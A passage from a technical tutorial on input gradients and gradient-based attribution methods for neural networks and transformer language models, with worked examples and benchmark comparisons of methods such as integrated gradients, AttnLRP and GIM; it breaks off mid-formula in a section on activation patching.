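# Training neural representations to agree with input gradients for interpretability

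## What input gradients are and what can be trained to agree with them

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into other numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Its input gradient measures how one output would respond to a very small change in each input. The gradient has one entry per input, so researchers can lay it over the photograph as a heatmap. These heatmaps often misrepresent what the network relied on, though many researchers have read them as showing exactly that. Some researchers look for a better way to draw the heatmap. Others change the network by adding a condition during training that its gradient, its internal features or an explanation it produces must agree with one another or with some outside standard. This second approach, in its modern form, dates from about 2017. *A Survey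 on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls such methods active, and calls methods that take a trained network as they find it passive. Most active methods add a term to the training loss, the number that training minimizes.

### The gradient and the chain rule

Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the input and S(x) for one chosen output. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives

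∇S(x) = (∂S/∂x₁, …, ∂S/∂xₙ).

Entry i of the gradient is the rate at which S changes as xᵢ changes and the other inputs are held fixed. For a small change δ, S(x + δ) is approximately S(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, so the gradient lists the coefficients of the linear model that best approximates the network near x. In a deep network, unlike a linear model, these coefficients vary from input to input, so each image has its own map.

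A network with several outputs has a gradient for each. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian, a table whose entry in row k and column i is ∂Sₖ/∂xᵢ. The choice of output matters. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of "dog" can rise just because the logit for "cat" falls, so its gradient mixes evidence about both. Probability gradients also shrink where the model is confident. Ross (2018) notes in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that they can be uninformatively small far from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes.

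Computing the gradient takes one application of the chain rule. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 1 when z is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 when z is negative ("off"). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the gradient as a sum over every path from an input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and slopes. Any path through a unit that is off therefore contributes zero. Backpropagation, which training already uses to adjust weights, computes this sum for all inputs in a single backward pass.

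### A network small enough to check by hand

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, illustrate the trouble with switched-off units in a network that has two inputs and one ReLU. The following weights reproduce their numbers:

z = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2,  h = ReLU(z),  S = 0.1 + 0.2h.

At x = (1, 1), z is 5, the unit is on and S is 1.1. Each input has one path to the output, so ∂S/∂x₁ = 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2 and ∂S/∂x₂ = 0.2 × 1 × 2 = 0.4. As a check, raising x₂ by 0.01 raises S by 0.004, to 1.104, which is 0.4 times the change in x₂.

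At x = (−1, −1), z is −1 and S is 0.1. The unit is off, so both products now contain a slope of zero and the gradient is (0, 0). A heatmap would show both inputs as irrelevant, even though setting x₂ to 0 raises S to 0.3 and setting both inputs to 0 raises it to 0.5. The inputs matter because they switched the unit off, but the gradient does not reflect this because no very small change switches it back on.

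### From gradients to attributions

Even where a gradient is not zero, it measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear forecast of an investor's capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which the investor can use to decide where to put the next euro. But if the investor has put 1,000 euros into the first investment and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the forecast and the second only 100. An attribution is a score for each part of the input, meant to express how much that part contributed to the output. A saliency map displays attributions over the input, as a heatmap on an image or as shading on words, though many papers also call a map of the plain gradient a saliency map.

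The simplest correction is gradient times input, which scores input i as

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

Gradient-times-input multiplies each input by its gradient. This estimates how much the output would drop if that input were set to zero, assuming the output keeps changing at the same rate along the way. In a language model, each word enters as a vector called an embedding, whose individual numbers mean nothing to a reader. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) explains that the method therefore combines the products across the whole vector into one score per word. Multiplying by the input doesn't help when a unit is switched off, because the gradient through that unit is zero and the product is still zero.

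Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to get past such flat regions. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

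In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In the small network, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (−1, −1), z equals 2 − 3α along the line, so the unit is on for the first two thirds of the line. The average gradient is (0.133, 0.267), which gives scores of −0.133 and −0.267. Their sum is −0.4, which equals the change in S from 0.5 to 0.1.

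| | x = (1, 1) | x = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output S | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Input gradient | (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | (−0.133, −0.267) |
| Loss of output when one input becomes 0 | (0.2, 0.4) | (0, −0.2) |

All the methods give the same result where the unit stays on. At (−1, −1), even the two methods that detect an effect give different results. Setting x₁ alone to zero changes nothing, because x₂ is enough to keep the unit at zero, whereas integrated gradients gives x₁ a third of the credit.

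When inputs interact, there are several defensible ways to divide credit among them. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs from baseline to actual value, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues grant that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. They defended their method by axioms instead, and argued that no other method of accumulating gradients along a single path treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers then found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired with different sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Training a network to have the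 right attributions therefore requires first choosing a definition of attribution.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and shortcuts

An explanation such as an input-gradient map can be judged by its faithfulness or its plausibility. Many papers had conflated these two standards before Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated them in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it.

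They invent a system that has only plausibility. It colours random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because the odd-looking colourings coincide with the model's errors, even though the colouring has nothing to do with the model's computation.

In the opposite case, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, and the resulting map also highlighted pixels on a leaf. A viewer who expects only the butterfly to matter will think the map is faulty. If the network does use the leaf, the map is faithful, but a test that counts how much attribution falls inside a box around the butterfly will give it a lower score. Tests of this kind remain in use. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues,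 2026) lists localisation metrics, which compare maps with annotated objects, alongside deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add the highest-scoring pixels and record the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human labels cannot test faithfulness at all, because they record what a model ought to do.

Deletion also has a weakness, because the score may drop simply because the network was never trained on images with missing regions. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem and notes that proxies for it give conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, for particular models and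 inputs.

The distinction matters in practice because networks learn shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but are not part of the intended task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned position rather than shape, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once position no longer predicted the label. They also describe a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and did reasonably well by combining that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from other hospitals.

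A test set from the same source as the training data cannot expose a model's reliance on a shortcut, such as a token in a medical image, because the shortcut works there too. A faithful saliency map could expose it by highlighting the token, which would look implausible to a radiologist and so alert them to the problem.

### Two lines of work that met

The technique of training a gradient is older than the habit of reading one. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted small changes in the input to leave the output where it was, because they expected such a network to do better on new data. They added a gradient penalty, a term that depends on the input gradient, to the ordinary loss L. In the usual modern notation they minimised

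L + λ Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient here is that of the loss, so it also depends on the correct label. Minimising it means differentiating a derivative, which takes a second backward pass and gives the method its name. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) describes this as the earliest known attempt to penalise large derivatives with respect to the input. In the same period Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, trained networks to respect invariances that they could specify beforehand, such as that a slightly rotated character is still the same character. Neither project aimed at explanation.

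Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues introduced input gradients as explanations in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010). They defined the explanation of a single prediction as the gradient of the class probability, and tested this on a model that used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations. When they averaged the gradients over 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top, and five known to counteract those substructures had a mean rank of 138. For steroids, the gradients for one harmful substructure, the epoxide, were just below zero, consistent with earlier knowledge that steroids are immune to it. A single ranking for all compounds would have hidden this exception.

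The same work discusses vanishing gradients. The predicted probability of a class peaks at the centre of a cluster of its examples, so its gradient there is zero. Second derivatives can still show which input matters, though not in which direction. Where the function is completely flat, second derivatives fail too.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman brought the idea to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). For each pixel, they took the absolute value of the derivative of the class logit and kept the largest value across the colour channels. To show that the maps located objects, they turned them into bounding boxes and entered a 2013 localisation contest. Their error was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had learned from annotated locations while their method had not. Ancona and colleagues point out that taking the absolute value hides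 whether a pixel counts for the class or against it.

Ross's thesis, which builds on research from 2017, joined the two lines of work by applying a gradient penalty to input gradients used as explanations. Ross argues that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. If they don't, training can improve the explanations without changing the behaviour.

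### Four kinds of agreement

Researchers have since tried to bring several different pairs of things into agreement, with different hopes for each.

The gradient can be trained to agree with a human annotation. A person makes an annotation mask by marking which parts of a training input should or should not matter. In Ross's version, called right-for-the-right-reasons training, a penalty shrinks the gradient wherever the mask marks the input as irrelevant. The aim is a model that does not rely on a known shortcut and so keeps working when the shortcut disappears.

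Training can instead give the gradient a general property, such as being small, smooth or sparse, which doesn't require marking individual examples. Drucker and Le Cun's penalty is one example. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) revived it to keep predictions stable when the input changes slightly, including when an attacker chooses the change to cause an error. The penalty should help with this and may also make gradient maps cleaner, but a network that is less sensitive to its input may still respond to the wrong features.

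Some networks produce an explanation vector, a list of weights that accompanies each prediction. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that these weights describe how the prediction behaves. Self-explaining networks add a penalty on the gap between the explanation vector and the gradient, to make the explanations accurate at least near each input.

Finally, a network's weights or internal features can agree with its inputs or gradients. A ReLU network is a linear function wherever the on-off pattern of its units stays fixed, and the input gradient is its effective weight vector there. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) trains a classifier so that its Jacobian resembles the input image, and reports greater robustness than earlier gradient penalties. B-cos networks build a related alignment into each layer by using units that respond strongly only when their weights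 point in the same direction as their input. Other methods use gradients to shape a representation, which is the vector of activations a layer computes for an input. The aim is to let people read the parts of the computation directly, with less need for a separate attribution method.

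## Computing input gradients in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture of most large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding for each one. The embedding is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. In most current models, a normalisation step rescales the vector before each block and again after the last layer. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, then turns the final vector at the last position into logits for the next token.

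Backpropagation goes through these steps in reverse. Because each block adds its output to the stream, the gradient at the block's input is the gradient at its output plus whatever comes back through the block. Standard software computes the exact derivative automatically. But the exact derivative is often a poor estimate of how much a token contributed, and researchers have traced much of the error to normalisation, multiplication and the softmax in attention.

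### Choosing the output number

A language model has one logit for every entry in its vocabulary, and a gradient needs a single number S. The simplest choice is the logit z_c of the token c that the model predicted. However, adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so the gradient of one logit can include effects that make no difference to the prediction. The log-probability avoids this. Its gradient is

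∇ log p_c = ∇z_c − Σₖ pₖ ∇zₖ,

which subtracts the average gradient over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Like the gradient of a probability, this gradient fades when the model is confident. The difference between two logits, z_a − z_b, cancels whatever raises both and doesn't fade with confidence, but it answers a narrower question: why a rather than b?

To study subject–verb agreement, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explained the difference between the logits of two verb forms and checked whether the scores fell on the verb's subject. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, explained the positive output minus the negative one in a film-review classifier. They found no consistent bias between male and female names, but "lee" and "barry" pushed the classification towards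 positive, while "castro" and "chan" pushed it towards negative. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, report that the choice of output to explain also affects the map in image transformers. In some experiments, they replaced the target logit with a contrast between two classes.

The choice of scalar to differentiate determines the vector that the backward pass starts from. Let y be the final normalised vector and w_k the unembedding row of token k, so that z_k = w_k · y. The gradient with respect to y is then w_c for the logit of token c, w_c − Σₖ pₖwₖ for its log-probability, and w_a − w_b for the difference between the logits of tokens a and b. The rest of the backward pass applies the same linear map to this vector in all three cases.

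*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) generalises this by starting from any direction v at y. Its Semantic Scope uses w_c and so explains one logit. Its Fisher Scope is for cases such as translation, where many next words are acceptable and no single logit is the obvious target. It uses the direction in which a small movement of y changes the whole distribution most, which can be calculated from the logits and the unembedding alone. Differentiating the usual measure of that change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would not work, because the divergence is at its minimum when y has not moved and its gradient there is zero. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. Lengthening y scales all the logits together, so this scope explains how sharply peaked the prediction is. Each scope needs one backward pass, which in one of the paper's examples took 0.027 seconds,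 compared with 0.069 for the forward pass.

### Normalisation

The next step back divides a vector by its own size. In the root-mean-square version, leaving out a learned scale, yᵢ = xᵢ/σ, where σ is the square root of the mean of the squared entries plus a tiny constant ε. If G is the gradient arriving at y and n is the length of the vector, the gradient at x is

∂S/∂xᵢ = (1/σ) · (Gᵢ − yᵢ (y · G)/n).

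The second term appears because raising xᵢ also raises σ, which shrinks every entry of y. Doubling x barely changes y, so the gradient has almost no component along x. Gradient times input, summed over the vector, is therefore close to zero.

If x = (3, 4) and S is the first entry of y, then σ is 3.54 and S is 0.849. The gradient of S is (0.181, −0.136), and multiplying it by the input gives 0.543 and −0.543, which sum to zero. Ali and colleagues derived the same result for LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, and called it relevance collapse. The fraction of relevance that remains is 1 − Var/(ε + Var), or about one millionth when the variance is 1 and ε is one millionth.

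They fix this by treating σ as a constant during the backward pass. This makes σ a frozen factor, meaning that it depends on the input but that dependence is left out of the derivative. The gradient in the example becomes (0.283, 0), and the scores become 0.849 and 0, which add up to S. The first score is right, since setting that entry to zero removes 0.849 from S. The second is wrong because freezing σ keeps only an entry's direct contribution and discards its effect on the scale of the other entries. Setting the second entry to zero lowers σ and raises S to 1.414, so the entry's true effect is −0.566, close to the ordinary score of −0.543.

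### Gated MLPs and double counting

Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which each hidden unit multiplies two numbers computed from the same vector x. Only one of them, the gate, passes through a smooth nonlinear function before the multiplication. By the product rule, the gradient flows back through both branches, and each branch's gradient is scaled by the other branch's value.

Both terms are correct as derivatives, but their sum overstates the contribution of x. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, illustrate this with the product of a query and a key, two vectors from the attention block, reduced here to single numbers. Let X = 3, with weights 4 and 5, so that Q = 12, K = 15 and A = QK = 180. The gradient is

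∂A/∂X = 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120,

and multiplying by X gives 360. But setting X to zero changes A by only 180. The first term holds K fixed while Q changes, and the second holds Q fixed while K changes, so each of them alone already accounts for the full 180.

Edin and colleagues divide the gradient by two at each such product, which gives 180. They do this in three places: the gated MLP, the product of attention weights and values, and the product of queries and keys. Halving better estimates the effect of removing X, but it makes the derivative less accurate. Raising X to 3.01 increases A by 1.2, as the ordinary gradient predicts, while the halved gradient predicts 0.6. Halving also assumes that both factors depend fully on the component being scored. If an earlier component feeds only the key, the ordinary gradient counts its effect once, and halving counts only half of it. Edin and colleagues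 acknowledge that the correction is too coarse in such cases.

### Attention and self-repair

In an attention block, each position has a query vector q, and every position it can attend to has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector Vⱼ. The attention score for position j is aⱼ = q · kⱼ/√d, where d is the dimension of the key. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights sⱼ that sum to one. The output is o = Σⱼ sⱼVⱼ, so the query and keys determine how much each value contributes.

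If G is now the gradient at o, the gradient for value Vⱼ is sⱼG, so positions with large weights receive most of it. The gradient for the weight sⱼ is gⱼ = G · Vⱼ, which measures how much the output would gain from more of what position j holds. This second gradient then has to pass through the softmax. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

∂sⱼ/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ), and ∂sₖ/∂aⱼ = −sₖsⱼ for k ≠ j.

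The chain rule adds up the effects on all the weights:

∂S/∂aⱼ = gⱼ sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖ sₖ sⱼ.

Because the weights sum to one, 1 − sⱼ equals the sum of the other weights. Substituting that and collecting terms gives the result of Edin and colleagues:

∂S/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ).

The gradient for a score therefore depends on differences between positions. If all positions with appreciable weight hold equally useful information, each difference is either zero or multiplied by a tiny weight, so the gradient is close to zero.

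In their example, the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the values are the scalars (1, 1, 0). The output is 1 and, if S is that output, g = (1, 1, 0). The formula gives 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0 for the first score, and likewise 0 for the second. Removing either score moves its weight to the other position, which holds the same value, so the output doesn't change. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They compare it to a firing squad of two, where preventing either soldier from firing doesn't save the victim, so testing one soldier at a time would suggest that neither is responsible.

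The queries and keys receive their gradients only through the scores. The query's gradient is Σⱼ (∂S/∂aⱼ) kⱼ/√d and each key's is (∂S/∂aⱼ) q/√d. When the score gradients for some positions vanish, the earlier components that helped direct attention to those positions receive no gradient for doing so, even if those components were necessary as a group.

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in language models by taking the most important one per cent of attention weights and keeping cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. They found it in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. The count depends on their thresholds, but the interventions support the self-repair account, since removing the two largest scores together in these cases consistently had a larger effect than the summed effects of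 removing each alone.

To keep the gradient from vanishing, they recompute the softmax during the backward pass at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by T = 2 before exponentiating. This doesn't change the model's output. The higher temperature makes the weights more even, so positions with different values of g count for more in the sum. Because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, consider a version of the example with scores (5, 5, 0). The weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the gradient for the first score is 0.0017. At T = 2 the weights are 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the same formula gives a gradient of 0.019. This is eleven times larger, but still much smaller than the drop of almost 1 from removing both high scores.

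Edin and colleagues chose this repair by trial, as the one that best approximated joint removal and produced faithful scores. The repair also assumes that a change to the input would disturb all the interacting scores at once. If a change would disturb only one, the small ordinary gradient is correct.

### From a vector to one score per token

The backward pass gives each token embedding a gradient vector with as many entries as the embedding, often thousands. A map over words needs one number per token, and different ways of reducing the vector can rank the tokens differently. Suppose one token has embedding (1, −1) and gradient (2, 2), and another has embedding (3, 1) and gradient (0.5, 0). The first token ranks higher by the Euclidean length of the gradient, 2.83 against 0.5. The second ranks higher by the dot product of gradient and embedding, 1.5 against 0. This dot product is gradient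 times input summed over the vector.

The length, or L2 norm, of the gradient is the largest change in S per unit of movement that any tiny shift of the embedding could cause. It has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it, and most directions in which the embedding could shift lead to no actual token. The dot product keeps the sign and estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with a vector of zeros. That vector usually isn't a token's embedding either, so Edin and colleagues measure the difference from the embedding of a whitespace token instead. Arras and colleagues used the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or the squared L2 norm because, unlike the plain L2 norm, these can be added up when a word spans several tokens.

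Semantic Scope's norm and gradient times input both start from the target logit, so Liu and colleagues could compare them directly. They replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. They used 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and a German–English translation dataset. Across six models with one to four billion parameters, each method did better in six of the twelve comparisons. The norm did better in all four on Llama models and gradient times input in all four on Qwen models, so neither is a safe default.

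Changing the starting direction helped more. The better of Fisher and Temperature Scope significantly beat the strongest baseline in ten of the twelve settings, although the test measured the probability of one particular token and neither scope uses the identity of that token. On LAMBADA with Qwen2.5 3B, Temperature Scope scored 1.55 and gradient times input 1.39, where higher is better. Many of the other gaps were only a few hundredths. On translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients won clearly, 1.34 to 1.20.

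### Conservation and relevance propagation

Freezing and halving originated in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer. The shares, called relevances, ideally sum to the output score at every layer. This property, called conservation, is a layer-by-layer form of the completeness that integrated gradients has for the input as a whole. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the sum.

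Ali and colleagues showed that gradient times input is one such scheme. In transformers, it breaks conservation at normalisation, as above, and at attention, where the output depends on each token through both its value and the attention weights. In a test on images of digits, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the model's output.

They restored conservation by freezing σ and all the attention weights, then computing gradient times input as usual. To test the scores, they started with a blanked-out sentence, put words back in order of importance and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. On SST-2, a film-review dataset, this average was 0.847 for plain gradient times input, 0.855 with the attention weights frozen, 0.907 with σ frozen and 0.908 with both frozen. Nearly all of the gain came from freezing σ. On longer reviews from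 IMDB, freezing only the attention weights lowered the average slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911.

With the attention weights frozen, queries and keys receive no relevance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance through them. Its rule for products gives each factor half the relevance, as Edin and colleagues later did. Its softmax rule is equivalent to gradient times input for that step and deliberately drops some relevance. A softmax over N inputs returns 1/N even when all its inputs are zero, so *AttnLRP* treats part of the output as a constant that belongs to no input. For normalisation, it derives the same frozen σ from a Taylor expansion. Arras and colleagues later showed that the whole method is a modified gradient times input, which makes it simpler and faster to run.

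Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves of model output. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with Llama 2 7B, gradient times input scored 0.18, integrated gradients 4.05, the frozen-attention method 7.85 and AttnLRP 10.93. In an image transformer, AttnLRP scored only slightly higher than frozen attention, 6.19 to 6.06, when both used the same noise-reducing rule. In Mixtral 8x7B, which has additional softmax steps that route tokens to different sub-networks, the token AttnLRP ranked highest was part of the correct answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for frozen attention.

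You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, reached the opposite ranking using a different test. They removed one token at a time from inputs to BERT, an older language model, on two sentiment datasets. The frozen-attention scores correlated better with the resulting changes in output than AttnLRP's did. Freezing helped most in the middle and late layers, where they suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule adds error. The two findings are compatible because the tests treat interchangeable tokens differently. Removing each token separately assigns little importance to tokens that can substitute for each other, whereas cumulative removal eventually takes out all of them, so a method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

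You et al. also found that the halving rule's scores depend on how the programmer arranges a calculation. With x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, the product x₁x₂x₃ is 24. The rule assigns the factors 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as x₁(x₂x₃). The function and its gradient are the same either way, and setting any one factor to zero lowers the product by 24. In a small attention network without a softmax, where the products can also be grouped either way, the two groupings again gave different scores.

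### Reproducing the output with frozen factors

If σ, the attention weights and the MLP gates are all frozen, every remaining operation is a multiplication by a fixed matrix or an addition. In models whose linear layers add no constants, the whole network then acts on the embeddings as a set of matrices, one per token. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, called these matrices the detached Jacobian, J⁺, and showed that they reproduce the final vector:

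y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ.

The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ at 32-bit precision. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reduced it to below 10⁻¹³ at double precision for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same embeddings, gave a result far from the output. B-cos networks are designed to have a similar exact linear summary, while Golden obtained one from existing models without retraining.

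Although the matrices are large, a few directions account for most of each one's effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", where Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", some of these directions translate into likely next words such as "most" and "first", or into prompt words such as "bridge". Computing all the matrices for eight tokens took about ten seconds on one graphics card. The Jacobian lens, a method for reading internal features, also uses Jacobians of language models.

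Exact reconstruction doesn't show that credit is assigned correctly. In the product 3 × 4 = 12, freezing either factor assigns all 12 to the other, and both choices reproduce the output exactly. Golden's matrices hold only for the input that produced them, so even a slightly different prompt needs new ones. They treat the scale, gating and attention values computed for that input as fixed. An ordinary gradient, as Arras and colleagues note, doesn't make this simplification, but it explains the derivative of the logit rather than the logit itself.

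Freezing attention omits the most from the gradient. A token may matter mainly because its key draws attention to it, or because it changes a later query and so redirects attention to another token. The frozen-attention gradient leaves out both effects. In training, a penalty on a token's frozen-attention score would therefore push the model to take less from the token's values, but would not directly push it to reduce the token's influence on where attention goes.

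| | Normalisation | MLP gate | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Differentiated | Differentiated | Differentiated |
| Frozen-attention LRP | Frozen | Differentiated | Frozen |
| AttnLRP | Frozen | Halved at the product | Halved, with a softmax rule |
| GIM | Frozen | Halved at the product | Halved, softmax at T = 2 |
| Detached Jacobian | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |

### GIM on circuits and tokens

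Edin and colleagues call their combination of a frozen σ, halving and a raised temperature Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). They first tested it on finding circuits, the small sets of connections inside a model that produce a particular behaviour. Activation patching tests a connection directly by replacing its activation with the value from a contrasting input and measuring the change in output. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate that change for every connection in one backward pass, but its errors can be large. GIM changes only the gradient in this estimate.

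The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps the top-scoring connections, replaces the rest with activations from the contrasting input and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The result is 0 if none remains and 1 if the preference is as strong as in the full model. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of this result as the share of connections kept rises from none to all. The tasks are choosing the right name in a sentence about two people (indirect object identification), two-digit arithmetic, synthetic multiple-choice questions and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

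| Task | Model | Attribution patching | With integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| Indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | 3.54 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 2.54 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 |
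| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 2B | 1.49 | 1.64 | 2.52 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 1.08 | 1.53 | 2.36 |
| ARC, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| ARC, challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| Average | | 0.93 | 1.56 | 2.13 |

GIM scored highest of all the methods tested in ten of the eleven settings. The exception was GPT-2, where patching each connection directly scored 2.30. A score above 1 means that the partial circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. A method achieves this by leaving out connections that work against the answer, so CPR rewards methods that distinguish helpful connections from harmful ones. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the sign of the scores and penalises any departure from the full model, GIM did about as well as attribution patching with integrated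 gradients. Edin and colleagues object that this measure penalises methods for correctly finding harmful connections.

They also scored input tokens, using seven models with one to nine billion parameters and six datasets. The main measure, comprehensiveness, is the average relative fall in the output as they progressively replaced the highest-scoring tokens. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with Llama-3.2 1B, gradient times input scored 0.18, integrated gradients 0.20, AttnLRP 0.66 and GIM 0.69. GIM's small lead over AttnLRP is typical, but AttnLRP scored higher on some pairs of model and dataset. On hate-speech detection with Qwen-2.5 1.5B, for example, AttnLRP scored 0.85 and GIM 0.80.

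Edin and colleagues then removed one repair at a time. On BoolQ with Gemma-2 2B, comprehensiveness fell from 0.59 to 0.09 without halving, to 0.37 without the frozen σ and to 0.53 without the raised temperature. Halving mattered on every dataset and model. Freezing σ usually helped, but with Qwen-2.5 3B comprehensiveness was higher without it on five of the six datasets. The evidence was weakest for raising the temperature, the one repair aimed at attention self-repair. Removing it lowered comprehensiveness in 17 of 30 model-dataset combinations and raised it in nine, even though Edin and colleagues had chosen T = 2 using two of the same datasets.

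## Checking a gradient score against an intervention

A gradient score predicts how much the output would change if a token or an internal activation took some other value. Researchers can test this prediction for a limited number of tokens or activations by making the change and measuring the output. Anyone who plans to train against the score needs to know how accurate it is, because the training will also act on the score's errors.

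### Activation patching and its linear estimate

Activation patching swaps in an activation from a contrasting prompt, which differs from the original in one controlled way. A language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and a contrasting prompt swaps a name so that "Mary" no longer fits. If a is the activation of a component, such as an attention head, on the first prompt, a + δ its activation on the other and M the chosen output number, the effect of the patch, once the later layers have recomputed, is

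Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

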